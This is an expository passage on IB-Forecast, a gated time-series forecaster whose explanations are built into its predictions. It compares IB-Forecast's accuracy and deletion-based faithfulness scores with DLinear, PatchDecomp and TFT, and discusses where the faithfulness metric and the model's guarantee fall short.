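Another approach is to build a forecaster that has to calculate its forecast from its explanation. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* introduced one in July 2026, called IB-Forecast. It rescales each series by its recent average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then subtracts a learned daily or weekly pattern $Q$. It cuts the remaining deviations $D$ into patches of 12 values. A small transformer opens or closes a gate for each patch, and only the open patches reach the function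 $f$ that predicts future deviations:

$$D = \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma} - Q, \qquad \hat{Y} = \mu + \sigma\big(f(m \odot D) + Q^{+}\big)$$

Here $X$ is the recent history, $m$ is 1 for open patches and 0 for closed ones, and $Q^{+}$ is the same pattern continued over the forecast period. The open patches are the explanation. Closing a patch's gate means assuming that the patch followed the usual pattern. Closed gates occur throughout the training of $f$, so they do not put it in an unusual state.

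This reduces accuracy only slightly on most of the benchmarks. Over five datasets, IB-Forecast's mean squared error was 0.344, compared with 0.343 for TQNet, the best of the conventional forecasters on those datasets, and 0.356 for PatchTST. On traffic data with 862 series, IB-Forecast's error was 9 percent higher than TQNet's.

The study also tested three existing forecasters that people consider readable. DLinear forecasts with weighted sums of past values, PatchDecomp adds up one contribution per patch, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) shows how much weight it gives to each time and variable. For each one, the study deleted the inputs that its explanation ranked highest and measured how far the forecast moved, then kept only those inputs and measured again. If the explanation is good, the first shift should be large and the second small. The score is the first shift minus the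 second, each divided by the shift from deleting every input, so a score near 1 is good.

| Forecaster | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| TFT | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

PatchDecomp's contributions add up exactly to the forecast, yet two of its scores are negative. This may be partly because the study ranked patches by the average size of their contributions. Two patches with large, opposite contributions would both rank near the top, but deleting them together might barely change the forecast.

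A faithful explanation can still score low. DLinear's explanation is exact, because it is the weights that produce the forecast, but it scored only 0.387 on ETTh1. The test kept or deleted about 14 to 20 percent of the inputs, while DLinear's forecast depends on values throughout the window. The test therefore favors forecasters that rely on few inputs, which IB-Forecast's training encourages. A score of zero can also be better than chance, since random rankings of IB-Forecast's inputs scored between −0.55 and −0.68.

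An explanation can also get a perfect score without being informative. When the researchers removed the part of training that limits the number of open gates, every gate opened and the score rose to 1.0, although the explanation no longer excluded anything. Forecast accuracy did not reveal such failures. Letting the gates open partway cut the score from 0.96 to 0.62 but barely changed the forecast errors.

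The decoy test used artificial data containing a pulse that determined the future and a weaker, noisier copy of it as a decoy. IB-Forecast identified the real pulse well when $\beta$, a training setting that penalises open gates, was 0.1, but selected the decoy when $\beta$ was 0.02. The models for ETT and weather data also used 0.02, although other settings differed, so they will not necessarily select a decoy. The test also does not measure faithfulness, because if a forecaster uses the decoy, a faithful explanation has to include it.

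The guarantee that closed patches cannot affect the forecast holds only while the gates, the average and the standard deviation stay fixed. The transformer also uses closed patches to set the gates, so a change in a closed patch can open or close another patch's gate.

IB-Forecast also explains a forecast by its inputs, not by its hidden nodes. An open patch shows that $f$ received those 12 values, but not whether they raised or lowered the forecast. For the weather data, $f$ is a network, and two of its hidden nodes could receive the same open patch and change the forecast in opposite directions. The gates would look the same whichever node had the larger effect.
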